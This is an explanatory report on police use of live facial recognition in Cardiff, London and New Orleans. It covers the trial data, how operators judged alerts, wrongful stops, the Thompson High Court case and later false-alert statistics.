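At the start of the Champions League deployment, the system could in theory analyse ten faces in each of 30 frames a second, or 300 faces a second, but the laptops couldn't keep up. The force halved this limit the next day and had reduced it to 50 by the last two autumn rugby matches. NEC later recommended a limit of 20.

One researcher at the Champions League recorded a delay of 90 seconds between the system detecting a match and the operator receiving the alert. A person walking at a normal pace covers more than 100 metres in that time. An operator said this made the tool "operationally useless". Delays of one or two seconds were more common, but they happened when the crowd was densest and officers had the most trouble finding anyone.

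The system could also fail without any obvious warning. As spectators left the Scotland match in February 2018, it kept running but stopped detecting faces during 15 to 20 minutes of very dense crowds. The software could use only one of the laptop's four processors, and that one had probably reached its limit. An operator who receives no alerts may easily conclude that nobody on the watchlist is present. The visible sign of the failure was that the white boxes the system normally drew around detected faces were missing from the video feed.

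The force had also paid for a mobile phone app to send alerts to the officers in the street. The app had to be on the same secure wireless network as the laptop, and it kept disconnecting without the officers or operators realising. Some alerts also arrived late. The force never adopted the app, so officers still needed the operator to tell them who to look for.

How well a person could be described depended on how the operator had set the cameras. Facial recognition needs a close view of the face, which leaves out much of the person's clothing and surroundings. Fussey and colleagues describe an alert for somebody cycling down Cardiff's main shopping street. The bicycle was outside the picture, so officers could not understand how the person had disappeared so quickly. Zooming out shows more of the scene, but when an officer used to CCTV did this, the extra load stopped the system from detecting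 faces.

Poor light restricted when and where police could use live facial recognition. Neither algorithm worked after dark, and many of the Cardiff events took place on winter evenings. In London, the Metropolitan Police justified deployments around Leicester Square by pointing to crime linked to its nightlife, but ran them during the day because the cameras performed badly in low light.

### Training the operators

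The force trained 38 operators for the Champions League. An NEC software engineer taught them in small groups. The sessions lasted about three hours, and Davies and colleagues call them "quite basic". After a slideshow, the trainees practised using the software, creating a watchlist and adding their own pictures to it. Police officers later held a larger briefing on the practical side of the operation, including how to work with the teams in the street.

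This training taught operators to run the system but did little to prepare them for comparing strangers' faces. It also misled them about the similarity score, which the trainers said indicated the probability that two pictures showed the same person. But the trainers did tell operators to rely on their own judgement when deciding whether to send officers to stop someone.

After the Champions League, formal training stopped. New operators got brief instructions from a colleague who had used the system before, so bad habits could easily pass from one operator to the next.

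Of the 31 Champions League operators who replied to the survey, only 23 per cent had any experience of CCTV or surveillance, and the same share disagreed that the training had covered everything they needed. After the event, all of them felt confident or very confident about using the system again. They had learned to work the software, but they had seen few credible matches and often heard nothing from the officers who made the stops, so their confidence is weak evidence of how well they judged faces.

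### Testing how many people the system misses

The logbooks can't show how many wanted people walked past without causing an alert, because the police don't know who was in the crowd. The blue watchlist, made up of the force's own staff, was supposed to solve this problem. The force knew when these staff were near the cameras and could have counted how often the system flagged them, but operators did not keep the necessary records.

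The researchers therefore ran a small trial at the Italy rugby match in March 2018. Seven volunteers put their photographs on the watchlist and walked past the cameras more than 90 times in all. They varied their speed and direction, looked down at a phone, walked in a group, and wore hats, scarves, glasses or false moustaches. The system recognised them on 76 per cent of the walks, or 81 per cent if the first condition, a slow walk straight towards the camera, is left out. That condition should have been easy, and the researchers couldn't explain why the system did so badly on it, so there is no good reason to prefer the higher figure.

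Caps and glasses lowered the scores most, and people who jogged past also tended to score lower. One volunteer was blinking and trying not to laugh in his watchlist picture, and the system missed him half the time. If the volunteers all did the same number of walks, he accounts for about three in ten of the misses.

Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018), the press announcement of the study, presents the 76 per cent as the live system's general accuracy, but Davies and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions. It did not test people of different ethnic backgrounds or performance in poor light. One van at that match also seems to have kept the old threshold of 0.55. If the volunteers walked past it, the system would have recognised them more easily than at 0.59. The trial also measured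 only the true recognition rate, not how many strangers the system would flag.

### What a commander should settle first

A commander should first decide who belongs on the watchlist and what officers will do if they find them. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes a December deployment in Cardiff city centre, where the watchlists included 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The court counted eight of the ten alerts as true matches, but the police made only two arrests. Some of the force's watchlists also included people who were merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes, and officers may have no action to take even when the operator judges such a match correctly.

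The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) makes a senior officer, the authorising officer, responsible for approving the criteria for including people on a watchlist. It asks forces to take all reasonable steps to use the most recent or suitable picture of each person and to consider how much the person may have aged. Forces should load the pictures no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts. The Cardiff results suggest some further decisions, and most bad choices become apparent fairly quickly.

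| Decision before the deployment | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Who is on the watchlist, and what officers will do on finding them | Officers confirm who someone is but have no reason to act |
| Which photograph to use for each person | The same entry keeps matching different passers-by |
| The threshold, given the expected crowd | Too low: operators reject almost every alert. Too high: the system misses staff who walk past as a test |
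| Where to point the cameras, and at what time of day | The system draws few boxes around faces, or officers can't find people from the operator's description |
| How many faces the computer must process | Alerts arrive late, or the video freezes when the crowd thickens |
| Where the street team stands and how operators contact it | An operator accepts a match, but nobody is available to stop the person |
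| Who operates the system, and how they train | Identity checks show that many accepted matches are wrong |
| What operators must record | The system's files contain alerts that are missing from the logbook |

A commander can correct many of these mistakes on the day, for example by replacing a bad photograph or raising the threshold. A threshold that is too high is harder to notice because operators just receive few alerts. The College of Policing says that a force can measure how many listed people the system recognises only by adding known people, such as its own staff, to a blue watchlist and counting how often they pass the cameras. It also warns forces against focusing too much on raising that number, because this may produce more false alerts.

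## Judging a live alert in the control room

Fussey and Murray describe six London deployments of live facial recognition between June 2018 and February 2019, two each at Stratford, Soho and Romford. Officers tried to stop most of the people the system flagged. When they stopped someone and checked, it was usually the wrong person.

Fussey observed for more than 50 hours, mostly beside the officers in the control room. He wrote down what happened after each alert and later compared his records with those of the Metropolitan Police's evaluation team. His records have one big advantage over the South Wales logbooks, because they show whether the match was right for every completed stop. Their weakness, which is common in fieldwork, is that an observer in a police van can't change the conditions to see what would have altered an officer's mind.

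The system raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray leave out three that came before the street teams were in place, and one that repeated an earlier match. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people, usually in a crowd, and checked the identity of 22. Eight of the 22 were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

| Deployment | Alerts counted | Rejected | Person lost | Wrong match | Right match |
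|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| All six | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Nobody knows how many of the 16 rejections were right, because officers let those people walk on. Some must have been right, since two of the matches rejected on 18 December paired people of different sexes and one in February paired people of different ethnicities. Other rejections were less clear-cut.

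A table in the later journal article by Fussey and colleagues adds up to 43 alerts, 27 of them judged credible and nine correct. These totals differ from the original report's because the table includes a second alert for one man at Romford. The system first matched him at 14:30 on 31 January, and officers stopped him and found that he was no longer wanted. At 15:48 he walked past the cameras again and set off the second alert, which the officers ignored. The text of the article still uses the original figures.

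Officers accepted the first seven of the 42 alerts, including all those from the two days at Stratford, but only one of the seven was right. The first rejection came at 13:28 on 17 December, midway through the third deployment, when the system matched a passer-by to a much older woman on the watchlist. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts. Fussey and Murray noticed officers growing more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on, which may explain part of the change. But the share they rejected went up and down, falling from six in nine at the second Soho deployment to two in eight at the next. The watchlists had also grown from a few hundred people to about 2,000, and the force brought in better cameras for Romford.

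Officers' judgement mattered most when alerts had low scores. Fussey and Murray list the scores for Soho and Romford, where seven of the 37 alerts scored above 0.60. Six of those seven were correct, and officers rejected the other. Of the 30 alerts that scored 0.60 or less, officers rejected half, lost four people and stopped 11, nine of whom were the wrong person. A threshold just above 0.60 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops, but the police would also have missed two of the eight people they correctly identified. The sample is too small to set a threshold by, but it suggests that officers were too willing to trust weak matches.

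### Three alerts

At 14:22 on 17 December the system matched a passer-by in Soho with a score of 0.57. The officer reviewing the pictures decided almost instantly that the match was credible and tried to radio a description to the street team. The radio didn't work inside the van, and the tablets that should have shown the street team the picture weren't working either. He leaned out of the van and tried again. When that failed too, he ran after the person himself, who by then had crossed almost the whole length of Leicester Square.

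The match was wrong. When the observers had more time to compare the two pictures afterwards, they could see that the face on the watchlist had moles that the face from the camera lacked. The eyes were also different colours, though this was hard to make out at first.

The broken radio used up the time the officer could have spent comparing the pictures, and he also had to chase somebody across a square. He might have missed the difference anyway, but officers in the same van did reject a match with a slightly higher score four minutes later.

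The alert at 13:00 the next day had the opposite outcome. Officers had rejected all four of that day's earlier matches. This one scored 0.63, the highest of the day, but they could not enlarge the picture. Of the two officers watching the screen, one left the van quickly to intercept the person. The other stayed to study the two faces and was gradually concluding that they probably belonged to different people, because one looked older. The radios were again working badly. Before the second officer had finished deliberating, the first had stopped the person and checked their identity. The match was correct, and the police arrested the person.

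Fussey and Murray argue that this success doesn't justify rushing out after every alert, since every other match that day was either incorrect or rejected. That slightly overstates the case, because officers accepted two more matches in the afternoon but lost both people in the crowd. Nobody checked the identity of any of the other eight people, so apart from the obvious mismatches, the argument relies on the same kind of judgement that soon failed at 13:00.

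Something similar happened at Romford on 14 February. The control room rejected a match that scored only 0.56, but officers in the street had received the alert separately and stopped the person anyway. That match was also correct. Of the eight people the police correctly identified in six deployments, the control room had rejected one and was close to rejecting another. These errors were discovered only because colleagues acted before the control room decided, or despite its decision. The 16 rejections may include other errors.

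The third case is the only alert in ten hours at Stratford on 26 July. The control room judged it credible and asked the street team to stop the person, who had already disappeared into the crowd. She was later found using the shopping centre's security cameras, and an identity check showed that she was not the person on the watchlist. Fussey and colleagues appear to describe the same incident, without giving the date. In their account, the alert came late in the afternoon and matched a woman to an entry for serious firearms offences. The officers had been standing too close to the cameras, and she had gone into the busy shopping centre before they could reach her.

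With that alert, officers faced nearly every pressure that might hurry them: a quiet day, a frightening offence and a few seconds to act. It's impossible to tell which of these mattered. Officers had accepted all four alerts at Stratford the month before, so they may have needed no special reason to accept this one.

### What pushed officers towards a stop

The briefings before each deployment warned officers never to rely on an alert alone, but some also praised the technology extravagantly. On 28 June, an officer said it was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". A briefing in July called it "very accurate, despite misinformation".

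Even if the first claim had been true, it would only have meant that the system flagged every listed person who passed the cameras. It could still have flagged dozens of people who weren't on the list. An officer about to start a shift is unlikely to make this distinction and may conclude that the alerts are reliable. Fussey and Murray heard fewer such claims at later deployments, and found that the system's operators held more cautious views.

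Similarity scores also influenced decisions. In South Wales, operators often read scores aloud, especially high ones, despite their training. In London, Fussey several times saw a high score sway a decision towards stopping someone. This was not unreasonable, since the highest scores performed well in London, but it meant that the officer's judgement was no longer an independent check on the software.

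Some officers also considered the offence on the watchlist entry. In Cardiff, each alert showed the colour of the watchlist it came from, and operators at the Champions League final grew worried when they could not find somebody from the red list, which indicated danger. The London operators had to judge whether a match was more likely than not to be right, and a firearms offence does not make that more likely. An officer who accepts a weaker match because the person might be carrying a gun is deciding how much risk to take. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because someone could die if the person is missed.

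Officers had the least time to decide when the street team stood close to the cameras, as at Stratford. Most of the matches that could be checked were wrong, so Fussey and Murray think commanders should give operators more time, even if this makes people harder to intercept. But the street team can lose people. At 13:50 on 18 December, the system matched a man only as he passed through the bottom of the picture, with his clothes out of view. The control room could tell the street team little except that he was in his twenties and had blond hair. Leicester Square was crowded before Christmas, and the team never found him.

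Control room officers sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding whether the match was credible, so that the street team could start looking sooner. Each time, the street team tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. At 11:20 on 31 January, for example, officers sent the Romford team to look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. It was the coldest day of the winter, and the description fitted too many people. After the team failed to find her, the officers in the van decided that the match had probably been wrong.

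Fussey and Murray suggest that police should make clear whether such a message means "watch this person" or "stop this person". Officers could follow the person at a distance while colleagues looked at the pictures. If the control room rejected the match, the person would not have to prove who they were.

Alerts also came in clusters. At 15:27 on 14 February, the system matched a woman in Romford, and the officers in the van disagreed about whether to stop her. They radioed her description to the street team, who lost her, and the officers in the van then decided that she wasn't the person on the watchlist. A second alert came one minute after the first. The control room was too busy to deal with it, but an officer in the street saw it on a handheld device and stopped the person, who was not on the watchlist. The control room rejected a third alert at 15:31, and no more came for the next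 16 minutes.

Officers often had nothing to do between clusters of alerts. Fussey and colleagues suggest that a bored officer may welcome an alert as a chance to act, and so be more inclined to accept it. This is plausible, but the London trials produced too few alerts to test it. Fussey and Murray recommend that researchers measure whether officers accept more matches, and make more mistakes, after long periods of inactivity. Operators at the Champions League final in Cardiff were instead bored by a constant stream of alerts, nearly all of them false.

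When officers in the London van disagreed about a match, they always resolved it by trying to stop the person. By the second Romford deployment this had become an explicit policy. Under this rule, a second officer can add stops but can't prevent one that the first officer wants to make. Suppose each of two officers would accept three in every ten false alerts, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them would accept about five in ten, so the pair would stop more innocent people than either officer working alone.

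Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". It came as much from how officers worked together as from their trust in the software, since several people could start a stop and hardly anyone could prevent one. Sending a description early led to an attempted stop, as did a disagreement. At Romford, officers with handheld devices never refused to stop someone whose match the control room had accepted, but they frequently stopped people it had decided to leave alone.

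A police commander could defend the presumption on the grounds that a stop may be the only way to find out who somebody is. The two correct matches that the control room rejected or nearly rejected support that view. But the 14 people whom officers stopped by mistake had to prove their identity because they resembled someone else. One man at the first Stratford deployment had to prove his identity twice, because officers running a separate knife search nearby had stopped him minutes earlier over his reaction to their metal detector. They had found nothing wrong.

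### Why South Wales was different

In South Wales, a disagreement between operators did not always end in a stop. The two forces used systems from the same manufacturer, so the London rule was a police choice, not a requirement of the technology.

Welsh operators also had more reason to doubt the system. They had rejected thousands of alerts at the Champions League final, so they were unlikely to treat the next one as unusual. In London, an alert might be the only one of the day, so officers had few chances to learn how often the system was wrong. All five alerts they checked at Stratford were false, yet they accepted the first two in Soho as well. Perhaps five mistakes over two days, nearly five months earlier, were not enough to change the officers' habits.

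Operators can also trust the system too little. During one Welsh deployment, an operator became visibly frustrated and began to lose trust in the system because his van was producing hardly any correct alerts. On the same day, colleagues elsewhere in the city centre used it to find and arrest several people. Because he was judging the system by his own van's alerts, he might have been too quick to reject a correct match if someone on the watchlist had then walked past.

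The operators in both places also differed in experience and method. They usually worked in pairs, and some normally did office jobs and had never done anything like this. In some pairs, one operator described the face on the screen while the other looked for it in the crowd. In other pairs, both operators studied the pictures, comparing the eyes, nose, mouth, jaw and hairline. Fussey and colleagues conclude that officers deferred to the system largely out of habit, although some consistently resisted doing so.

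### The argument for "assisted" recognition

Fussey and colleagues use this evidence to argue for the term "assisted" facial recognition, which the Cardiff evaluation had proposed, rather than "automated", the usual term at the time. Police make decisions at every stage, from compiling the watchlist to approaching the person, so two forces using similar software got different results.

The Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for leaving officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. Fussey and colleagues think the court overlooked a third area of discretion, whether to accept a match. They think facial recognition software, like the law, guides officers without determining what they do. Sociologists who observed police in the 1960s found that officers didn't simply apply legal rules, but decided when and against whom to use them.

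The second part of the argument is that the software changes how an officer comes to suspect someone. An officer who recognises a wanted man in the street starts with his own memory. With live facial recognition, the computer produces a possible match, and the officer starts by looking for reasons to accept or reject it. The watchlist also directs officers' attention to people the police already know. Fussey and colleagues call this "bureaucratic suspicion" because it begins with a record rather than anything the person has just done. In the Stratford case, a match briefly linked a woman who was out shopping to a stranger's firearms record.

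They also point out that although officers choose the threshold, a higher setting makes the software discard more of the doubtful matches before anyone sees them, leaving fewer for people to judge.

The term "assisted" fairly describes who has the final say, but it could also make the officers sound more in control than they were. An officer who accepts seven suggestions in a row, six of them wrong, is relying mostly on the software. Fussey and colleagues accept that the software frames what officers see and primes them to suspect someone. The new term is useful mainly as a reminder that the police are responsible for the stop.

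### The force's own evaluation

The Metropolitan Police evaluated the trials separately, focusing on how well the technology performed. Its team agreed the basic counts with Fussey and Murray so that both studies would use the same numbers. The team also used a blue watchlist of the force's own staff and volunteers, and worked on a way to account for crowd size and how long the cameras ran.

Much of the difference between favourable and unfavourable readings of the trials comes from whether evaluators divide false alerts by the size of the whole crowd. Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments* gives an average of one false match per 1,000 people for earlier versions of the software, over four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. The figure comes from a report by the National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute,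 which tested a newer version for the force. The article doesn't identify the deployments, but its description roughly fits the Soho and Romford trials.

A commander can't tell from a rate of one in 1,000 how many false alerts will lead to a stop, though the rate may be a good result for the software. Fussey and Murray mainly criticised the force for having no clear plan to find out how useful the technology was to policing. The force could have measured its officers' judgement in the same trials, since it knew who its volunteers were.

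Press coverage sharpened the disagreement. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was "81 per cent inaccurate". That figure counts as errors all 34 alerts that officers did not confirm as correct, including 20 they never checked. Fussey and Murray had warned against reading their figures this way. In Thompson's article, a senior officer, Duncan Ball, complained of their report's "negative and unbalanced tone" and insisted that the pilot had been a success. The force had seen a draft of the report before publication and chosen not to use its right of reply.

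Other researchers have since criticised the trials. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) criticises the Metropolitan Police for publishing no evaluation of racial or gender bias in the technology before the trials began. Yeung (2025), in *From Wild West to Responsible AI Testing in the Wild*, compares the London and Welsh trials with others in Berlin and Nice. The trials failed to demonstrate clear benefits, according to the University of Birmingham's summary of that study, *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. The Metropolitan Police took a different view and put the technology into regular use after its ten trials, as Adams reported at the time.

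The London results come from software that the force had introduced by November 2017 and ran at a threshold of 0.55, so they are no longer a sound basis for estimating how many of today's alerts are wrong. In a recent pilot in Croydon, the system raised one false alert while more than 470,000 people walked past, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during Live Facial Recognition pilot*. Staff there also monitor the cameras remotely, so an operator whose radio fails can no longer get out of the van and chase the person.

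## Stopping the person and checking identity

An officer who stops someone can look at the whole person from several angles for as long as the stop lasts. The officer can also ask for a name, check a passport and scan a fingerprint. Any of these checks may correct a wrong match, but some are much more independent of the alert than others.

An officer who looks at the person's face is mostly repeating the comparison the control room has already made. The officer compares a stranger with the same watchlist photograph, knowing that the software has matched them. Height, age or a scar may rule the person out, but two people who look alike in photographs will often look alike in the street too.

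The officer can check the person's name and date of birth against police records. These are new information, because the software used neither. A wanted person may lie about them, so the officer may ask for a document and then has to judge whether its photograph shows the person holding it. Even the Sydney passport officers made mistakes at this task. A fingerprint is the strongest of these checks if the police already hold the wanted person's prints.

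The officer also has to be willing to accept that the alert is wrong if the identity check shows it. An officer who is sure that the alert is right may take a nervous answer as a sign of guilt and assume a passport is fake, in which case the stop doesn't test the match.

### Handheld devices at Romford

During the London trials, the Metropolitan Police tried to give street officers a way to check a match before they stopped anyone. The tablets it issued at Stratford and Soho often failed, and officers rarely used them. For Romford it replaced them with smartphone-sized devices, which officers used often. According to Fussey and Murray, the pictures on the devices were meant to help officers find the right person and double-check a match that the control room had accepted.

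The double-check required the control room to decide first, but alerts reached the handheld devices and the control room at the same moment, so street officers could act before their colleagues had finished looking. The devices also had no threshold, so they listed possible matches, highest scores first, including some below 0.55 that the control room's system would not have reported.

At the second Romford deployment, on 14 February 2019, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times.

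| Time | Score | Control room | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:28 | 0.60 | Too busy to deal with the alert | Wrong person |
| 16:00 | 0.56 | Rejected the match | Right person, arrested |
| 16:16 | 0.61 and 0.57 (two entries for one person) | Still deliberating | Right person, arrested |
| 16:31 | 0.56 | Rejected the match after the stop | Wrong person |
| 17:12 | 0.57 | Rejected the match | Wrong person |

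In their text, Fussey and Murray count the 15:28 alert among those the control room had rejected, but in their table of alerts they record that the control room lacked the capacity to deal with it.

Street officers were therefore right in two of these five stops. The control room ordered three other stops that day in which officers checked someone's identity, and it was right in one. There are too few cases to tell which group judged faces better, but street officers caught at least one wanted person whom the control room would have let go.

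Street officers did not catch the control room's mistakes. Over the two days at Romford, the control room sent them after ten people. They lost two in the crowd, four were the right person and four were not. The officers could have declined the four wrong matches once they saw the person, but they stopped all four. They overruled the control room only to make additional stops. Fussey and Murray think the broken tablets at Soho probably made such overruling less likely there.

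Officers could also photograph someone with the handheld device and search the watchlist without waiting for an alert. On the morning of 31 January, an officer saw a person conceal their face while passing the van, thought this suspicious and took a photograph. The device returned a match to someone wanted for a serious offence, and the officer made an arrest. On the same day, an officer photographed a man who had avoided the cameras, telling him only while taking the picture, and the device found no match. The man received a £90 fine after a confrontation. Observers from civil liberties groups said police goading had caused it, while the police said the man had been abusive.

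In both cases an officer suspected the person before using the software, which reverses the usual order. This also meant that an officer could photograph someone at close range even if that person had avoided the cameras to protect their privacy.

### The schoolboy

At 16:31 on 14 February, five plainclothes officers acting on a handheld alert surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform about 20 metres from the van. They led him by the wrists into a side street while one of the two researchers watched from close by. The boy was visibly distressed. An identity check showed that the match was wrong, and a woman began shouting at the officers for treating a child like this.

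If the officers had waited for the control room, they would not have been told to stop the boy. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, spoke to his mother and told Fussey and Murray that the encounter had left him with a completely negative view of the police.

The officers could see his age whatever they thought of the match, and it was a good reason to send one person to ask his name. Senior officers recognised afterwards that they needed to change how officers approached people, but more than one said the force's culture made it hard for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to behave in the street.

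### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Metropolitan Police's live system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that works with young people affected by violence. The watchlist photograph was of his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

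In the BBC's *Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man*, Thompson says officers told him he was wanted and, when he asked what for, replied, "that's what we're here to find out". They let him go after about 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photograph of his passport.

It is less clear how much the passport helped. According to Holgate and Farbey, a picture of it on Thompson's phone let the officers confirm his identity, and they ended the stop after considering his brother's Police National Computer record. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment on the Met police's use of live facial*, Thompson says that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough" to convince the officers that the technology was wrong. Both accounts may be true if the officers accepted the passport only after checking the records.

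The officers' caution had some justification, because brothers can look alike and a wanted man might borrow his brother's passport or keep a picture of it on his phone. Fingerprints would have distinguished the brothers. But a family resemblance was also the most likely explanation for a false alert, and the officers had doubts before they asked for any proof. Thompson also had a reason to refuse. He told the court he feared the police would frighten innocent people into handing over personal data, which would then stay on a police database.

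### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Carlo brought a claim against the Metropolitan Police in May 2024. Thompson first argued that using live facial recognition on the day he was stopped had breached his right to a private life, because the force's policy set too few limits on who went on a watchlist and where the cameras were placed. The force rewrote the policy that September. He then withdrew this part of the claim in a settlement, and the force paid him.

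The court therefore never ruled on whether officers had treated him lawfully. The remaining challenge was to the new policy, which the claimants said still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to deploy the cameras. Holgate and Farbey dismissed it in April 2026. They found that the rules on why and where the police may use the cameras and whom they may look for, along with a compulsory proportionality assessment, were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

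They also quoted the new policy's rules for the stop. Officers must not automatically engage with someone because of an alert, and an alert should not be the only ground for an arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first. If someone does not comply and an officer honestly believes that an arrest cannot wait, the officer should make the checks as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards.

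The same policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to their review of the match and a risk assessment. This partly keeps the presumption to intervene seen in the trials, although officers still let some wrongly matched people pass without stopping them.

The case did not cover how officers apply these rules. Carlo's evidence described an officer at London Bridge in February 2024 who tried to stop a passer-by for covering their face. The officer accepted that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity". The judges refused to admit Carlo's statement, partly because it concerned police practice, while the claim concerned the terms of the policy. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Thompson said after the judgment that he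 would appeal, but an appeal on the same ground would not settle what officers should do when a wrongly matched person shows them a passport.

### Alerts straight to officers' phones

In New Orleans, police officers received live alerts from Project NOLA, a non-profit organisation run by a former officer, which operated more than 200 facial recognition cameras on homes and businesses. When the software found a possible match to someone on a wanted list, an app automatically sent officers the person's name and current location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Police had relied on the system for two years when The Washington Post revealed it in *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

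In 2022 the city council had already limited police facial recognition to certain violent crimes and required oversight by trained examiners at a state facility. But The Marshall Project (2025) explains that the council had assumed the police would run the searches. The alerts came from a private network and reached officers without going through those examiners.

At Romford, a control room was at least looking at the same alerts, even if street officers did not wait for it. In New Orleans, the app gave an officer a name and a place, and the officer may have had very little time. The officer can compare the name with a document, but knowing the name could also lead the officer to address a stranger as the wanted person and treat a denial as a lie.

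The police department suspended the alerts around the time of the investigation. By July 2025 the council was considering an ordinance to authorise the system, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025).

### Choices at the stop

Officers who have found the matched person still have several decisions to make, and each affects what a mistake costs.

| Choice | What the police gain | What it costs someone wrongly matched |
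|---|---|---|
| Watch from a distance while colleagues compare the pictures | Time to reject a bad match | Officers follow them, probably without their knowing |
| Send one officer to explain the alert and ask for a name | A quick check | A few minutes and some embarrassment |
| Surround the person or say they are wanted | Less chance of escape or violence | Fear and public humiliation |
| Accept an identity document | A quick end to most stops | They must have one with them and show it to the police |
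| Insist on a fingerprint | Protection against lies and borrowed documents | A longer stop, and a demand for more biometric data |
| Arrest the person if they refuse | A fuller check at a police station | The loss of their liberty because of a computer's mistake |

In the London trials, the force gave officers wording for the second of these choices. Officers were to hand over a leaflet, explain that the person had set off an alert, and ask for a name to verify both the person's identity and "the accuracy of the alert". This was a good way to begin because it let the person know that the system might be wrong, but it did not make clear whether they had to answer.

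The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that a live facial recognition alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, as Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reports. Police may ask questions, but without reasonable suspicion the person need not reply. On this view, an officer who has only an alert should treat the person as free not to cooperate.

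At Romford, officers could arrest anyone who refused a fingerprint scan and take them to a police station, and at least one person did refuse. A refusal may look suspicious because a wanted person has a reason to avoid the scan, but an innocent person may also refuse, on principle or out of distrust. If officers treat the refusal as the extra evidence they need for an arrest, they are in effect confirming the alert with something that happened only because of the alert.

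Someone who cooperates with an identity check may still be arrested, even if the match was wrong. At 11:24 on 17 December 2018, the system in Soho matched a passer-by to someone on the watchlist with a score of 0.55, the lowest that could produce an alert. A fingerprint scan showed that they were different people, but also that the police wanted the passer-by for other offences. Those offences did not qualify for the watchlist, but officers made an arrest.

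## Reviewing live alerts when most are correct

Live alerts in London are now nearly always right. From January to August 2026, the Metropolitan Police deployed its cameras 240 times, and the system raised 2,372 alerts from about 4.0 million faces. Officers recorded only 13 of these alerts as false and made 1,230 arrests, according to the summed entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*. In the trials of 2018 and 2019, most of the people whose identity officers checked had been wrongly matched.

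Officers therefore stop the wrong person much less often than they used to. But this is weak evidence that they review alerts well, because they could achieve almost the same record by accepting every alert.

### How officers review alerts now

The engagement officer still makes the final decision on whether to approach someone, under both the College of Policing's guidance and Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, which covers the Home Office's immigration officers.

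Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, where an officer sitting in the control van received an alert. Colleagues nearby stopped a man, asked him a few questions and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned restrictions a court had imposed on him, not an arrest warrant.

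The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 at all of these deployments, compared with 0.55 in the trials. South Wales Police usually use 0.62, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. No law or formal policy sets the threshold. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, has suggested that police could lower it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. Officers used to reliable alerts would then receive less reliable ones while under great pressure to act.

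London's watchlists have grown from about 2,000 people in the last trials to between 15,000 and 19,000. They consist mainly of custody photographs, and Reuters reports that CCTV images are not accurate enough to use.

The College of Policing describes the similarity score as the extent of the likeness, whereas the South Wales trainers wrongly called it a probability. Its list of training topics covers how to respond to an alert, what the technology can do, how it affects people, and the law on human rights, data protection and equality. The list omits practice in comparing faces, although a force could include this in training on how to respond to an alert.

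Fixed cameras may change the work again, because a remote operator sees only the camera images and the officer in the street has to make any check that depends on seeing the person directly. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that police made 173 arrests in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026 in the Croydon pilot, where staff watched the feeds remotely. The force plans to use similar cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

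### Two ways to count false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for the year to September 2025, published that October, gave a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent. This is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives a much higher figure. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the numbers of deployments and alerts for that year.

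| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 240 |
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | About 4.0 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,372 |
| False alerts | 10 | 13 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,230 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 0.55% |

The two rates differ because very few faces cause an alert. If *F* is the number of false alerts, *N* the number of faces and *A* the number of alerts, then

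*F*/*A* = (*F*/*N*) × (*N*/*A*)

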